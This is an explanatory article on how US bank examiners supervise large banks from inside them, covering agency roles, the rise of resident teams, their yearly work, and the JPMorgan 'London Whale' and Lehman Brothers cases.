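# Embedded on-site supervision of large banks

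## What does it mean to supervise a bank from inside?

In embedded on-site supervision, a government agency or central bank assigns a team of its bank inspectors, called examiners, to a single large bank and gives many of them a regular desk inside it. The team reads the bank's internal reports, questions its managers throughout the year and tells the bank in confidential written findings what to correct. It does not run the bank. In the United States, resident examiners began working at the largest banks in the late 1980s. Nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses also have government inspectors on the premises, but most industries receive only occasional visits or none.

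### Why banks get closer attention than other firms

A bank's depositors can ask for their money at any time, but the bank has lent most of it for years, as mortgages and business loans, and keeps only a fraction in cash. If enough depositors come to doubt the bank, each does best by withdrawing before the others, and the rush can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. Recurring panics of this kind were among Congress's most serious concerns when it created the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1913, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Making Sense of the Federal Reserve*. They still happen, as in March 2023, when several American banks with assets of $100 billion or more, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed after heavy withdrawals of uninsured deposits. Two federal bank agencies attributed the withdrawals to material weaknesses in the banks' finances (Federal Register,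 2026).

Deposit insurance removes much of the reason for depositors to run on a bank. The US government guarantees each depositor's money up to $250,000 per bank, so most savers can ignore both rumours and reckless lending. An insured bank can therefore keep attracting deposits at ordinary interest rates while taking risks that would lead uninsured creditors to charge more or refuse to lend. Economists call this moral hazard. Because the insurance fund bears the loss if those risks turn out badly, someone has to monitor the bank as creditors would in other industries.

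A bank's failure also harms people who never dealt with it. Businesses lose a source of credit, and hurried sales of the bank's assets push down the price of similar assets that others hold. Managers do not bear these losses, so Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, expect supervisors to want a lower risk of failure than managers would choose. An examiner and a manager can therefore agree on the facts about a loan portfolio and still disagree about whether the bank should hold it.

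### Supervision and regulation

Regulators write rules for all banks, such as the minimum capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) that each must hold. Supervisors examine banks one at a time, checking whether each obeys the rules and whether its managers run it prudently. A bank can comply with every rule and still put most of its loans into one shaky industry. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* justifies supervision on the ground that no set of rules can anticipate every risk. It compares examiners to referees, who police the game without playing in it. The comparison fits enforcing rules better than judging prudence, because referees don't warn teams that their legal tactics are unwise.

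Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, described supervision as an effort "to generate specific effects for specific institutions" in a speech that the Regulatory Transparency Project discusses in *Quarles’ Conundrum of Bank Supervision*. He saw this as a difficulty for a constitutional republic, because agencies make rules in public under the Administrative Procedure Act, while supervision follows no comparable public process.

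### Which agency supervises what

Three federal agencies supervise banks, and which one takes the lead depends on the bank's charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which hold federal charters. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that have not. The FDIC also runs the insurance fund and winds up failed banks. State agencies also supervise state-chartered banks. Most banks belong to a holding company, a parent firm that may own several banks and other businesses. The Federal Reserve supervises all bank holding companies, whatever charters their banks hold.

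JPMorgan Chase illustrates how supervision is divided among agencies. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent, JPMorgan Chase & Co., because it is a holding company. The firm reported total assets of $4.4 trillion in its annual report for 2025. The OCC supervises its main bank, JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A., because the bank has a federal charter, as "N.A." ("National Association") indicates. The bank owns large subsidiaries in Britain and Germany, which have their own supervisors. The FDIC insures the bank's deposits. It also handles failed banks, and in May 2023 JPMorgan Chase acquired much of the failed First Republic Bank from it.

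A bank's risks can cross the boundaries between agencies. In 1999 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined how the agencies handled seven large banks, and it published the results in *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations* (2000). One national bank had important foreign operations in sister companies that were the Federal Reserve's responsibility, but it managed the risk of all its foreign business centrally, so the OCC's examiners looked at all of that business. Two agencies examining one firm can also repeat each other's work. The Federal Reserve's June 2026 review, *Supervisory Developments*, reports that the Fed's examiners now rely more on what the OCC and the FDIC have already done at the banks inside large holding companies.

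### Examinations, ratings, findings and orders

An examination is a review of a bank's activities, risk management and financial condition that examiners carry out under a legal power to inspect. Examiners ordinarily conduct a full on-site review every 12 to 18 months, as the OCC explains in *Examinations Overview*. At the largest banks, examiners instead spread narrower examinations across the year.

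A supervisory rating is a confidential grade. The best-known scale, CAMELS, is named for its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. The Federal Reserve grades the largest holding companies on a separate scale for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. On December 4 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of the agencies, completed the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The revision keeps the basic structure and ties the grades more closely to financial condition (FFIEC, 2026). Each agency must still adopt the new version. The OCC will use the old one until it does, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

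A matter requiring attention (MRA) is a confidential written finding that describes a deficiency and requires the bank to correct it. The Federal Reserve also issues a more urgent form, the matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA). At the end of 2025, the eight largest US banking groups had a combined 121 MRAs and MRIAs outstanding from the Federal Reserve. Examiners can raise concerns that do not warrant an MRA as supervisory observations, which do not bind the bank. In 2026, the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for MRAs, chiefly to material financial harm and violations of banking law (OCC, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention*, 2026).

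An enforcement action is a legal measure against a bank or the people who work for it. The agencies can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", the statute's term for seriously imprudent conduct, and can impose fines. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance. Formal actions are usually public, whereas MRAs are not, so outsiders often learn of a problem only after the bank has failed to fix it in response to a confidential finding. Banks have reason to avoid formal action. Hirtle and colleagues note that a bank that leaves findings uncorrected can face limits on its growth, dividends and mergers.

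### From travelling examiners to resident teams

Federal bank examination dates from the 1860s. Hugh McCulloch, an Indiana banker who became the first Comptroller of the Currency in 1863, wanted examinations to be central to the new national banking system, and Congress included them in the National Banking Act of 1864. The early examiners worked much like contractors, and the banks they inspected paid them $5 a day plus $2 for every 25 miles of travel. In 1887, one examiner had 90 banks in seven states, from Florida to Arkansas. According to the OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision*, some examiners hurried their work to avoid missing a train and waiting days without pay. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 introduced regular salaries.

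For many years afterwards, examiners typically came once a year, judged the quality of the loans and other assets on the date of the visit, and left. Doubts about this method grew as banking changed, and in 1974 the Comptroller, James Smith, commissioned a study that moved the OCC from verifying assets toward analysing a bank's systems and risks. The study also led to the agency's first system for monitoring banks remotely.

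In the first half of the 1980s the OCC and the FDIC relied more on off-site surveillance, while the Federal Reserve, according to a later FDIC history of the decade, largely kept up its annual examinations. Hiring limits under two presidents helped shrink the OCC's examiner force by 20 percent just as troubled banks multiplied. Banks and savings institutions then failed in numbers not seen since the Great Depression. The OCC concluded that off-site monitoring could complement visits but not replace them, and by the end of the decade it had placed examiners inside the 11 largest banks. That conclusion is reasonable, but the episode does not isolate the effect of relying on off-site monitoring. In the same years Congress loosened the rules on lending and deposit interest, and changes in tax law first fed and then ended a boom in speculative property.

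In the 1990s, examiners began to pay more attention to how banks managed risk. Derivatives and large trading desks allowed a bank to transform its risks in far less than the year between visits. Banks were also merging. GAO reported that the 25 largest organisations held 22 percent of the industry's assets in 1990 and 54 percent in 1998. The OCC set up a formal programme for large banks in 1995, and the Federal Reserve followed in 1997. Under both programmes, examiners first list a bank's activities, then judge how much risk each one carries and how well management controls it, and focus on the ones that concern them most. They still test individual transactions, but mainly to find out whether the bank's own controls work rather than to confirm the balance sheet, as earlier examiners did.

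This made the examiners' task feasible at a very large bank, but GAO described its drawbacks. Examiners came to depend on the bank's own models and reports. For some operations, they reviewed only what the bank's internal auditors had written. Officials at both agencies told GAO that examinations assume honest staff and records and do not aim to uncover fraud. A team that studies one bank can also miss a risk spread across many. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had borrowed from numerous banks. Examiners had identified individual loans to it, but the fund was not among any one bank's largest exposures, and nobody added the loans together until it was nearly too late.

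By 2008 the OCC had full-time resident teams at midsize banks as well as large ones, so examiners were already inside these banks when the financial crisis hit. The crisis alone is not enough to tell whether the banks would have done worse without them. The Federal Reserve responded to the crisis by centralising supervision. Until then its 12 regional Reserve Banks had worked with a good deal of independence, and each organised its large-bank teams in its own way. In 2010 the Federal Reserve created the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, which brought together officials from Washington and the Reserve Banks to direct the supervision of the largest firms and compare them with one another. Supervisors often make such comparisons through horizontal reviews, which examine one issue at several banks at once. A review of this kind might have caught the hedge fund's borrowing.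 The Federal Reserve's current programme for the largest US groups covers eight firms, which held $16.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, compared with $3.1 trillion for the 3,316 organisations in its community-bank programme.

### Four features that often get confused

Talk of examiners "inside" a bank conflates four things that an agency can choose separately. Legal access is the power to demand records and question staff. Continuity means monitoring the bank all year instead of during a single visit. A dedicated team works on only one bank and comes to know it well. Residence means that the team's regular desks are in the bank's building.

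| Arrangement | Legal access | Continuity | Dedicated team | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling national bank examiner, 1887 | Yes | No | No | No |
| OCC examiners of community banks, today | Yes | Some | No | No |
| Federal Reserve teams at large banks, 1999 | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| OCC teams at large banks, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OCC teams at large banks, 2020 pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interrupted |

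Community banks get modest continuity in their supervision, because the OCC's examiners generally live and work near them and speak with their managers at least once a quarter. When the pandemic restricted travel in 2020, examiners kept in touch with their banks remotely and relied more on monitoring markets and credit. A team can evidently work away from a bank's offices for a while without losing its access to the bank or its knowledge of it.

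The OCC's and the Federal Reserve's programmes of 1999 make the most useful American comparison, because they had similar aims and methods but differed in where examiners worked. In the cases that GAO reviewed, the OCC's examiners worked inside the bank all year. The Federal Reserve's examiners worked mostly from their own offices, visited for a main examination once a year, and in some cases also supervised other banks. Yet for two of the banks they could log in to the firm's information systems and read audit reports, management reports and the minutes of board committees, so in principle working in the building would have given them little extra information.

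The OCC believed that a permanent presence on site would make it easier to contact managers and staff, understand how the bank handled risk, and redirect work quickly when something changed. Staff at the Reserve Banks replied that their offices were close by and that they already had the information and the people they needed. They worried that working inside a bank every day would make them lose their independence and would be intrusive for the bank. Some of their superiors disagreed, and the Federal Reserve was already moving toward a permanent presence on site. GAO recorded these reasons but did not measure which arrangement caught more problems, so its comparison does not show whether a permanent presence worked.

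The OCC shared the worry about independence, so it rotated its examiners between banks and regularly lent members of its dedicated resident teams to examinations elsewhere. In December 2013 a panel of current and former supervisors from abroad, reporting at the OCC's request, advised it to move examiners out of the biggest banks, as American Banker reported in *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. The OCC planned to reduce the number of resident examiners rather than withdraw them all, and to move those who stayed to a different bank every five years, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*. It also reassigned some of its top experts to reviews of risk across the industry, as Compliance Week noted in *OCC Pushes Forward with New Approach to Bank Supervision*. The plan did not change examiners' legal right to see a bank's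 records.

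## What do examiners assigned to one large bank do all year?

Examiners on a large bank's team spend most of their time reading its internal reports and questioning its managers, and less on formal examinations. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes this work. All six authors worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) and had access to its internal time records. In 2016, the New York Fed supervised 12 of the 16 firms in the Federal Reserve's programme for the largest institutions. The authors aimed to explain the system without judging how well it worked. The nearest equivalent for the OCC is its examiners' handbook, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018, last amended in 2025), which is weaker evidence of what examiners actually do because it records what they should do.

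### What the law lets examiners see

Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code lets the OCC's examiners examine all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers and agents under oath. The Federal Reserve has similar authority over its member banks. Its examination manual interprets that authority as covering all of a bank's books, records and documents (*Examination Strategy and Risk-Focused Examinations*, 2008). For parent companies, the Federal Reserve relies on the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which lets it collect information and issue orders.

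Section 1820 of the same title requires a full on-site review every 12 to 18 months, so the law obliges examiners to visit a bank but not to be based there. At a large bank, the OCC meets this requirement by combining all the work its team does over the period. Under its handbook, the amount of on-site work is flexible.

Examiners get much of their daily access through custom. A New York Fed team may request any report or data that a firm produces, but in practice the firm routinely sends many reports and lets the team into its internal reporting systems. Standing meetings with managers are also customary. Because examiners have formal powers to fall back on, a manager has little to gain by refusing a routine request.

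### Who is on the team

In 2014, the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms averaged 12 full-time equivalent members, ranging from 8 to 21. About nine risk specialists also worked on each firm on average, with a range of 2 to 18. A typical firm thus had around 20 people working on it, and bigger, more complex firms generally had more.

A senior supervisory officer leads the team and deals with the firm's chief executive and directors. A deputy runs the team from day to day. The other members each follow a part of the firm and get to know the executives responsible for it. Financial analysts meet the chief financial officer to discuss earnings, capital and liquidity. Business line specialists follow the units that earn the firm's money, such as trading or lending. Corporate function specialists meet the chief operating officer about matters such as pay incentives and the firm's response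 to earlier findings. Risk specialists talk to internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff.

Before 2011, the New York Fed's risk specialists moved from firm to firm as projects required. The New York Fed then began assigning them to particular firms for long periods, having concluded from the financial crisis that supervisors needed to understand how a firm made its profits as well as how it controlled its risks. The share of risk staff who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one firm rose from under 5 percent to over 30 percent. These specialists report both to the team's leader and to the head of their risk department, so each has a superior who also sees other banks.

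| | OCC | New York Fed, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Examiner-in-charge | Senior supervisory officer |
| Size | Varies with the bank's annual plan | 12 on average, plus about 9 risk specialists |
| Workplace | Inside the bank | Moving from the bank to the New York Fed |
| Specialist support | Examiners for particular areas, plus experts from elsewhere in the agency | Risk specialists on long assignments |
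| Approval of the annual plan | A deputy comptroller | A committee from across the Federal Reserve |
| Does the bank see the plan? | Examiners discuss it with managers | No |
| Decision on the rating | Examiner-in-charge, after consulting superiors | The same committee |

The Federal Reserve's teams worked mostly from their own offices in 1999, later moved into the banks, and then began to move out again. Team members at the largest New York firms spent roughly 90 percent of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, and about 55 percent in 2014. By 2017 the New York Fed was relocating the teams to its own offices permanently. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, remote access to the firms' systems had removed much of the need to work on site, and the New York Fed wanted its examiners to share more information with one another and stay independent.

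The OCC was advised in 2013 to do the same, but its examiners still sit inside the banks. Its current web page, *Large and Global Financial Institutions*, claims a "continuous, on-site presence" at banks with more than $500 billion in assets and at those with a foreign parent. The page does not give the number of resident examiners, so there may be far fewer than a decade ago.

Both agencies rotate their staff. The Federal Reserve allows a senior supervisory officer to stay with one firm for five years, or longer in special circumstances. At the largest New York firms, completed assignments since 2000 had averaged only 2.3 years. A new leader brings a fresh view of the bank, but at that pace may go through the annual cycle only twice before handing over to someone who has to learn the firm from the start.

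### Planning the year

The team starts its annual cycle by assessing what could go wrong at the bank. The OCC's examiners use seven categories of risk: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic. The agency dropped an eighth, reputation, in March 2025. Examiners grade the amount of risk in each category as low, moderate or high, and grade how well the bank manages it from strong to weak. They combine the two grades into an overall level of concern and predict whether it will rise or fall over the next 12 months.

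The prediction lets examiners act before losses appear. An earlier edition of the handbook, the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2010), gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending standards while the economy is strong. Few of its borrowers have defaulted, but examiners may still record its credit risk as increasing. Managers can dispute such a judgment more easily than a list of bad loans because the bank's current results look good.

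The examiner-in-charge uses the assessment to write a supervisory strategy for the year, which sets out the team's goals, the work for each quarter and the number of examiner workdays needed. Examiners tell the bank's managers about the strategy as they draw it up and when they change it. Early notice helps the bank have the right people and records ready, but it also gives managers time to make things look better before examiners review them.

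The New York Fed's teams do not share their plans with the firm, and they have less say over what goes in them. A team's leader proposes the work on that firm, but the operating committee of the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee sets the final priorities and reviews each plan twice a year. The team often has more work than it has time for. It has to fit its own concerns around Federal Reserve programmes that review capital and liquidity planning at many firms, and it tries to leave some time free for surprises.

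### Reports and meetings

Once the plan is in place, the team routinely reads reports and asks questions. The reports arrive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, with detailed figures on each business's results and risks. Examiners are particularly interested in what the bank prepares for its senior managers and directors, because those papers show what the decision-makers knew when they made a choice. There is too much material to study in detail, so the teams mainly look for changes since the last report. That is a sensible way to use limited time, but it is less likely to catch a risk that has been large for years or one that the bank does not measure.

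Analysts at the New York Fed's offices help with the reading. Those in the liquidity department, for instance, work with detailed data on when each firm's assets and debts fall due. If they notice a shift in a firm's position, the team can raise it with the firm and investigate further.

Some meetings with managers have a set agenda, while others are open so that managers can raise whatever they think is important. Team members ask about recent decisions in the open meetings, with questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem. Examiners with the same specialty on different teams also meet, generally every week, to compare what they are seeing.

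OCC examiners must review the bank's condition every quarter, generally within 55 days of the quarter's end. They review its financial statements, update their view of each risk and, if necessary, change their strategy for the year. Significant changes need a senior official's approval. Three of these quarterly reviews are short updates, and the fourth is a full assessment that supports the annual ratings.

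In 2014, routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took up about 60 percent of staff time on the largest New York firms. Horizontal (cross-firm) work took 16 percent, examinations of single firms 13 percent, and "enhanced" monitoring, a closer look at one concern, 11 percent. These shares are rough because staff classified their own hours and the categories overlap. Eisenbach and colleagues also put cross-firm work at about half of what the teams did, so some of the time in the other categories presumably went to cross-firm projects.

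### A targeted examination

When examiners want a firm conclusion about one part of the bank, they carry out a targeted examination. The OCC's handbook uses the credit card business as an example. The examiner-in-charge first meets the managers to explain what the team will look at. The examiners then consider several risks together: whether cardholders will repay, whether fraud and processing errors are under control, how low introductory rates affect the bank's exposure to interest rates, and whether the bank gives customers the disclosures the law requires.

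The examiners do some of their own testing, in proportion to the risks they find. The amount also depends partly on the quality of the bank's internal audit, the department that checks the rest of the bank. Examiners must look at some of internal audit's working papers in every cycle, and no one may waive this. They usually don't review the outside auditor's papers unless something seems wrong. They rarely ask customers directly whether the bank's records are correct, and they need a deputy comptroller's approval to do so.

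At the end, the examiner-in-charge presents the findings to managers at an exit meeting and asks them to commit to corrections. A letter generally follows. The bank writes its own action plan, which should name the people responsible, set deadlines and address the cause of the problem. Examiners may suggest acceptable solutions, but the managers have to carry them out.

The New York Fed's version involves more documents. The team sends the firm a letter requesting information, writes a memo on the questions it intends to answer, records its conclusions in further memos, presents them at a closing meeting and finally issues a report. Colleagues and managers review every stage. Because this can take a long time, teams often prefer enhanced monitoring, which can involve the same meetings, data requests and tests with less formality and lead to the same penalties. But the formal route officially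 reserves people's time for the work, which helps a busy team.

### From a finding to the board's annual report

The more serious a finding, the more people outside the team have to agree to it. The OCC expects a discussion with senior officials, who confirm that they support the conclusions, before an examiner-in-charge holds the exit meeting. At the New York Fed, the risk departments and senior managers review findings that could lead to action against a firm, and the operating committee also reviews them for the largest firms. New York Fed staff must draw up formal enforcement actions together with staff of the Board of Governors, the Federal Reserve's governing body in Washington.

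Outside review can correct a team that has become too lenient or has taken a dislike to the bank's managers. It also prevents the examiners who know the bank best from acting alone on its most serious problems.

The team then has to follow up on its findings. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 MRAs and 160 MRIAs to the largest firms, compared with about 20 formal enforcement actions. For each finding, examiners read the bank's plan for fixing the problem, check what it has done and assess whether the fix will last. This often takes longer than a supervisory year. MRAs closed by the end of that period had taken 1.4 years on average, and those still open were already 1.7 years old on average. Given how quickly team leaders moved on, many must have inherited findings from a predecessor.

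Those firms had about 710 open MRAs and MRIAs in November 2014, while the eight largest US groups had 121 at the end of 2025. The earlier group was larger and included foreign banks and insurers, so the comparison is loose, but a team today probably has far fewer findings to track.

Once a year, the New York Fed's team proposes a rating based on its work and explains its reasons. Others in the supervision group review the proposal, and the operating committee makes the final decision. The committee typically considers all the largest firms together so that it applies the same standard to each. In 2014 these firms received grades from 1 to 5 for risk management, financial condition and other elements. The Federal Reserve has since moved them to its separate rating scale for large institutions.

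The OCC assigns its CAMELS ratings at least annually and sends the bank's board a report of examination once every cycle. The report gives the ratings, describes the bank's risks and weaknesses, and lists the corrections that managers or directors have promised. After the directors read it, the examiner-in-charge meets with the full board, or with a committee that includes directors from outside the bank, and senior OCC officials attend. Examiners normally raise a problem with managers before taking it to the board. They can go to the directors first if senior officials think the subject should be kept confidential, as it might be if the problem involved the managers themselves.

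### What has changed since 2025

On October 1, 2025, the OCC divided its bank supervision among three groups. According to the OCC (2025), one group covers banks with more than $500 billion in assets and all those with a foreign parent, another covers banks with $30 billion to $500 billion, and the third covers smaller banks. The head of each group reports directly to the Comptroller. Experts on subjects such as credit risk and accounting work in a separate office under the chief national bank examiner.

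In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told employees that she expected the Board's supervision division in Washington to shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026, from an authorised headcount of nearly 500 to roughly 350 (Bloomberg Law, *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%*, 2025). She hoped to do this mostly through retirements and voluntary departures, Banking Dive reported from her memo. The target does not cover examiners at the 12 Reserve Banks, who make up the dedicated teams; the New York Fed alone had about 675 supervisory staff at the end of 2014. The cut could still affect those teams, because the Board's staff issue the guidance the teams follow and help make enforcement decisions.

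Bowman had completed a reorganisation of the division by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). Public reports do not make clear whether the division has reached 350 people. The Federal Reserve is also restructuring bank supervision into five regions that follow state lines, with one regional leader in charge, according to Berry's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026). This change may affect the Reserve Banks, whose existing districts do not follow state lines. New York's district, for example, includes only parts of New Jersey and Connecticut.

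The Federal Reserve's programme for the largest firms has also shrunk. In February 2016 it covered 16 firms, of which eight were US banking groups, four were foreign banks and four were mainly insurers or finance companies. Only the US banking groups remain.

Examiners now spend more of their effort on the individual firm. The Federal Reserve has replaced its big annual horizontal examinations with smaller reviews of selected firms, which it will hold only if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. In the programme for the 33 large US and foreign firms just below the top eight, nearly every firm used to take part in a horizontal review with the same scope. Since 2026, examiners have grouped similar firms and left some out. Comparisons within a group should be more useful to its firms, but reviews of only a few banks are less likely to catch borrowing like Long-Term Capital Management's.

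The Federal Reserve's greater reliance on the OCC and the FDIC extends an old policy, since a 1999 law already required it to use other agencies' examination reports as far as possible. Its examiners now also rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem, and no longer test the fix themselves if they have judged internal audit to be effective. This saves time when the auditors are good, but if examiners have overrated them, the Federal Reserve may accept a fix that nobody outside the bank has tested.

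## What can a bank keep from examiners who work inside it?

A bank can keep a great deal from resident examiners without refusing any request. The law entitles them to every record, but they still have to know that a record exists, ask for it and read it. In early 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, or one for every 4,000 of the bank's employees. They learned from the press that one of its offices had built an enormous position in credit derivatives, on which the bank then lost more than $6 billion.

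Because there are so few examiners, they rely heavily on the bank's own reports. A reassuring total in a summary can hide a dangerous position, and a trader who misleads managers with the figures will mislead the examiners too. Examiners have time for few tests of their own. The OCC's trading specialists at a large bank typically completed four to six targeted examinations a year, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014).

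### The London Whale

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gave the fullest public account of the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). JPMorgan Chase had more deposits than it lent out, and its Chief Investment Office invested the difference, about $350 billion. The office's traders in London also ran the "synthetic credit portfolio", a collection of credit derivatives, which work like insurance on debt and pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. The bank described the portfolio as protection against losses on its loans.

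The usual measure of such a portfolio's size is its net notional amount, the face value of the debt that the contracts cover after offsetting contracts cancel out. That amount grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. Late that year the traders made about $400 million on a bet that paid off when the parent of American Airlines went bankrupt. The portfolio began to lose money in January 2012, and the traders responded by adding to it. By the end of March its net notional amount had reached $157 billion, so large that traders at other firms noticed the portfolio's effect on prices. They nicknamed the trader behind it the London Whale, and on April 6 the press reported on his positions.

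The bank's own monitoring repeatedly detected excess risk in the portfolio. The bank used five measures of risk, and in the first four months of 2012 the office exceeded its limits and warning thresholds more than 330 times. Managers repeatedly approved the excess or disputed the measure. The best known measure was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most that a portfolio should lose in a day on all but its worst days. In January the portfolio pushed the entire bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. At the end of the month the office adopted a new VaR model, which cut its reported figure from $132 million to $66 million and put it back under its limit, although it hadn't sold anything. The new model depended on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and it contained errors. The bank abandoned it in May.

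The loss did not endanger JPMorgan Chase, which still earned $21.3 billion in 2012, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014). The case is useful mainly because the Senate subcommittee could compare the bank's internal emails with what examiners had received, which outsiders can rarely do.

### What the bank withheld

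For years the bank's routine reports to the OCC gave figures for the Chief Investment Office as a whole, without breaking out the synthetic credit portfolio. Nobody told the examiners when the portfolio grew more than tenfold in 2011. At a quarterly meeting at the end of January 2012, the office told them it expected the portfolio to shrink, but the portfolio then tripled from its size at the end of 2011.

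Around the same time, the examiners stopped receiving some of the office's monthly reports, which contained data on its performance and on its internal checks of the values that traders assigned to their positions. The OCC also told the subcommittee that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, had once cut off the investment bank's daily profit and loss reports because he thought the agency was getting too much information. The bank later resumed them.

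After the press reports in April, the examiners asked about the trades. The bank replied with general assurances and more aggregate figures, which the examiners at first accepted. On April 13 its chief financial officer told investors that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators". The examiners did not learn until early May that the portfolio had lost $1.6 billion so far that year. When they asked whether the office had misstated the value of its positions, the bank initially denied it. In July the bank restated its first-quarter profit, lowering it by $459 million, because it no longer trusted the traders' valuations.

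JPMorgan Chase admitted mistakes but maintained that its senior managers had acted in good faith and never meant to mislead anyone. An unpublished OCC review completed in October 2012 concluded that the office's managers had not been forthcoming about their strategy, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General. Both accounts could be true of different people. If traders overstated the value of their positions, some of the executives who reassured the OCC were relying on bad numbers, and an examiner who received everything the chief executive received would have been misled too.

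### What the examiners received but did not use

The bank reported the breached limits and the change of VaR model in risk reports that it regularly sent to the OCC. In its review, the OCC acknowledged that examiners could have recognised the danger from reports available to them. The examiners also did not notice for months that the office's monthly reports had stopped, although a checklist of expected documents would have revealed it.

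An office whose official job was to invest spare cash probably seemed less urgent to examiners than the investment bank's trading desks, and its big gain in November 2011 may have looked like good news. But a hedge is supposed to make money when the bank's other assets lose it, so a sudden large profit is a reason to ask what the traders are betting on. The OCC drew this lesson in its review, and also advised examiners to read the reports of individual trading desks to check whether the summaries for executives left out anything important.

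The way the bank recorded the trades made them even harder to follow. It first booked them in the national bank, which the OCC supervised, and at the end of each month moved them to a subsidiary that the Federal Reserve supervised. The OCC's examiners knew about these transfers and considered them common practice, but told the Treasury Office of Inspector General that they did not know whether the Federal Reserve reviewed them.

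### Warnings that nobody pursued

Examiners had identified the office's weaknesses two years before the losses. After an examination in July 2010, the OCC issued an MRA about its lack of risk management policies. Ina Drew, who ran the office, objected. According to an internal OCC email that the subcommittee obtained, she told the agency that Dimon and other executives understood her investment decisions and that she had little need for more limits, controls or reports. The bank's formal response was unsatisfactory, but the OCC neither challenged it nor checked whether the office had complied. The examiners also had concerns about the office's internal auditors, but they issued no MRA about these and planned to look again in 2012.

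In 2008 the New York Fed planned to review the office's trading with the bank's own money. In 2009 a Federal Reserve team working on a horizontal review recommended a full examination of the office, and in 2010 the New York Fed planned to examine the office's governance and appetite for risk. The New York Fed carried out none of these examinations because it was short of staff and had other priorities. It also did not discuss its concerns with the OCC, which might have had people to spare. When it reorganised its JPMorgan Chase team in 2011, the team lost much of its knowledge of the office. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General declined to predict that any of these examinations would have uncovered the specific weaknesses behind the losses.

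Some of the criticism of the OCC benefits from hindsight, particularly the complaint that it overlooked individual breaches. Investigators who know how a case ended can easily pick out the few reports that mattered from the thousands that did not. The criticism over the neglected MRA does not depend on hindsight, because the OCC's procedures already required examiners to follow up on a bank's corrections, whether or not anyone foresaw a loss. The Treasury Office of Inspector General believed that a stronger and earlier response might have limited the losses, and its case is convincing at least on the MRA. It is less clear why the examiners did not follow up. They may have deferred to a successful bank or had too much work.

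### The monitors at Lehman Brothers

Four years earlier, government staff had worked inside Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, for the six months before its collapse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities firms, and the New York Fed sent them in March 2008, after a rival, Bear Stearns, nearly failed. RealClearMarkets' *At Lehman, Watchdogs Saw It All* (2010) reports that up to a dozen officials were there at times, with desks, phones and access to all of Lehman's books.

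Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman's failure, found that regulators knew a good deal about its liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets it would need if lenders stopped lending. Lehman's published figure for this reserve included assets it had already pledged to the banks that cleared its trades, according to The Economist (2010). Regulators knew by June that the reserve contained questionable assets, and they "acquiesced", Valukas testified, as Courthouse News' *Collapse of Lehman Bros. Examined* reported. The SEC and the New York Fed also tested whether Lehman could survive a run like the one on Bear Stearns. The SEC left the design of tougher tests to the New York Fed, according to a passage of Valukas's report that The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) quotes. Lehman failed the tests, and Valukas found no sign that either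 agency required it to do anything as a result.

The monitors did not know about a device that Lehman called Repo 105. In an ordinary repo, a firm borrows cash for a few days by handing over securities and promising to buy them back. The transaction is a loan, so the securities stay on the firm's balance sheet. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 percent of the cash and used the extra 5 percent to justify recording the transaction as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of a quarter, published its accounts, and then borrowed again to buy the securities back. This made its balance sheet look about $50 billion smaller in the first two quarters of 2008. Valukas found that Lehman had not disclosed the practice to its regulators. The monitors were free to read the books that recorded these transactions, but nobody asked about them.

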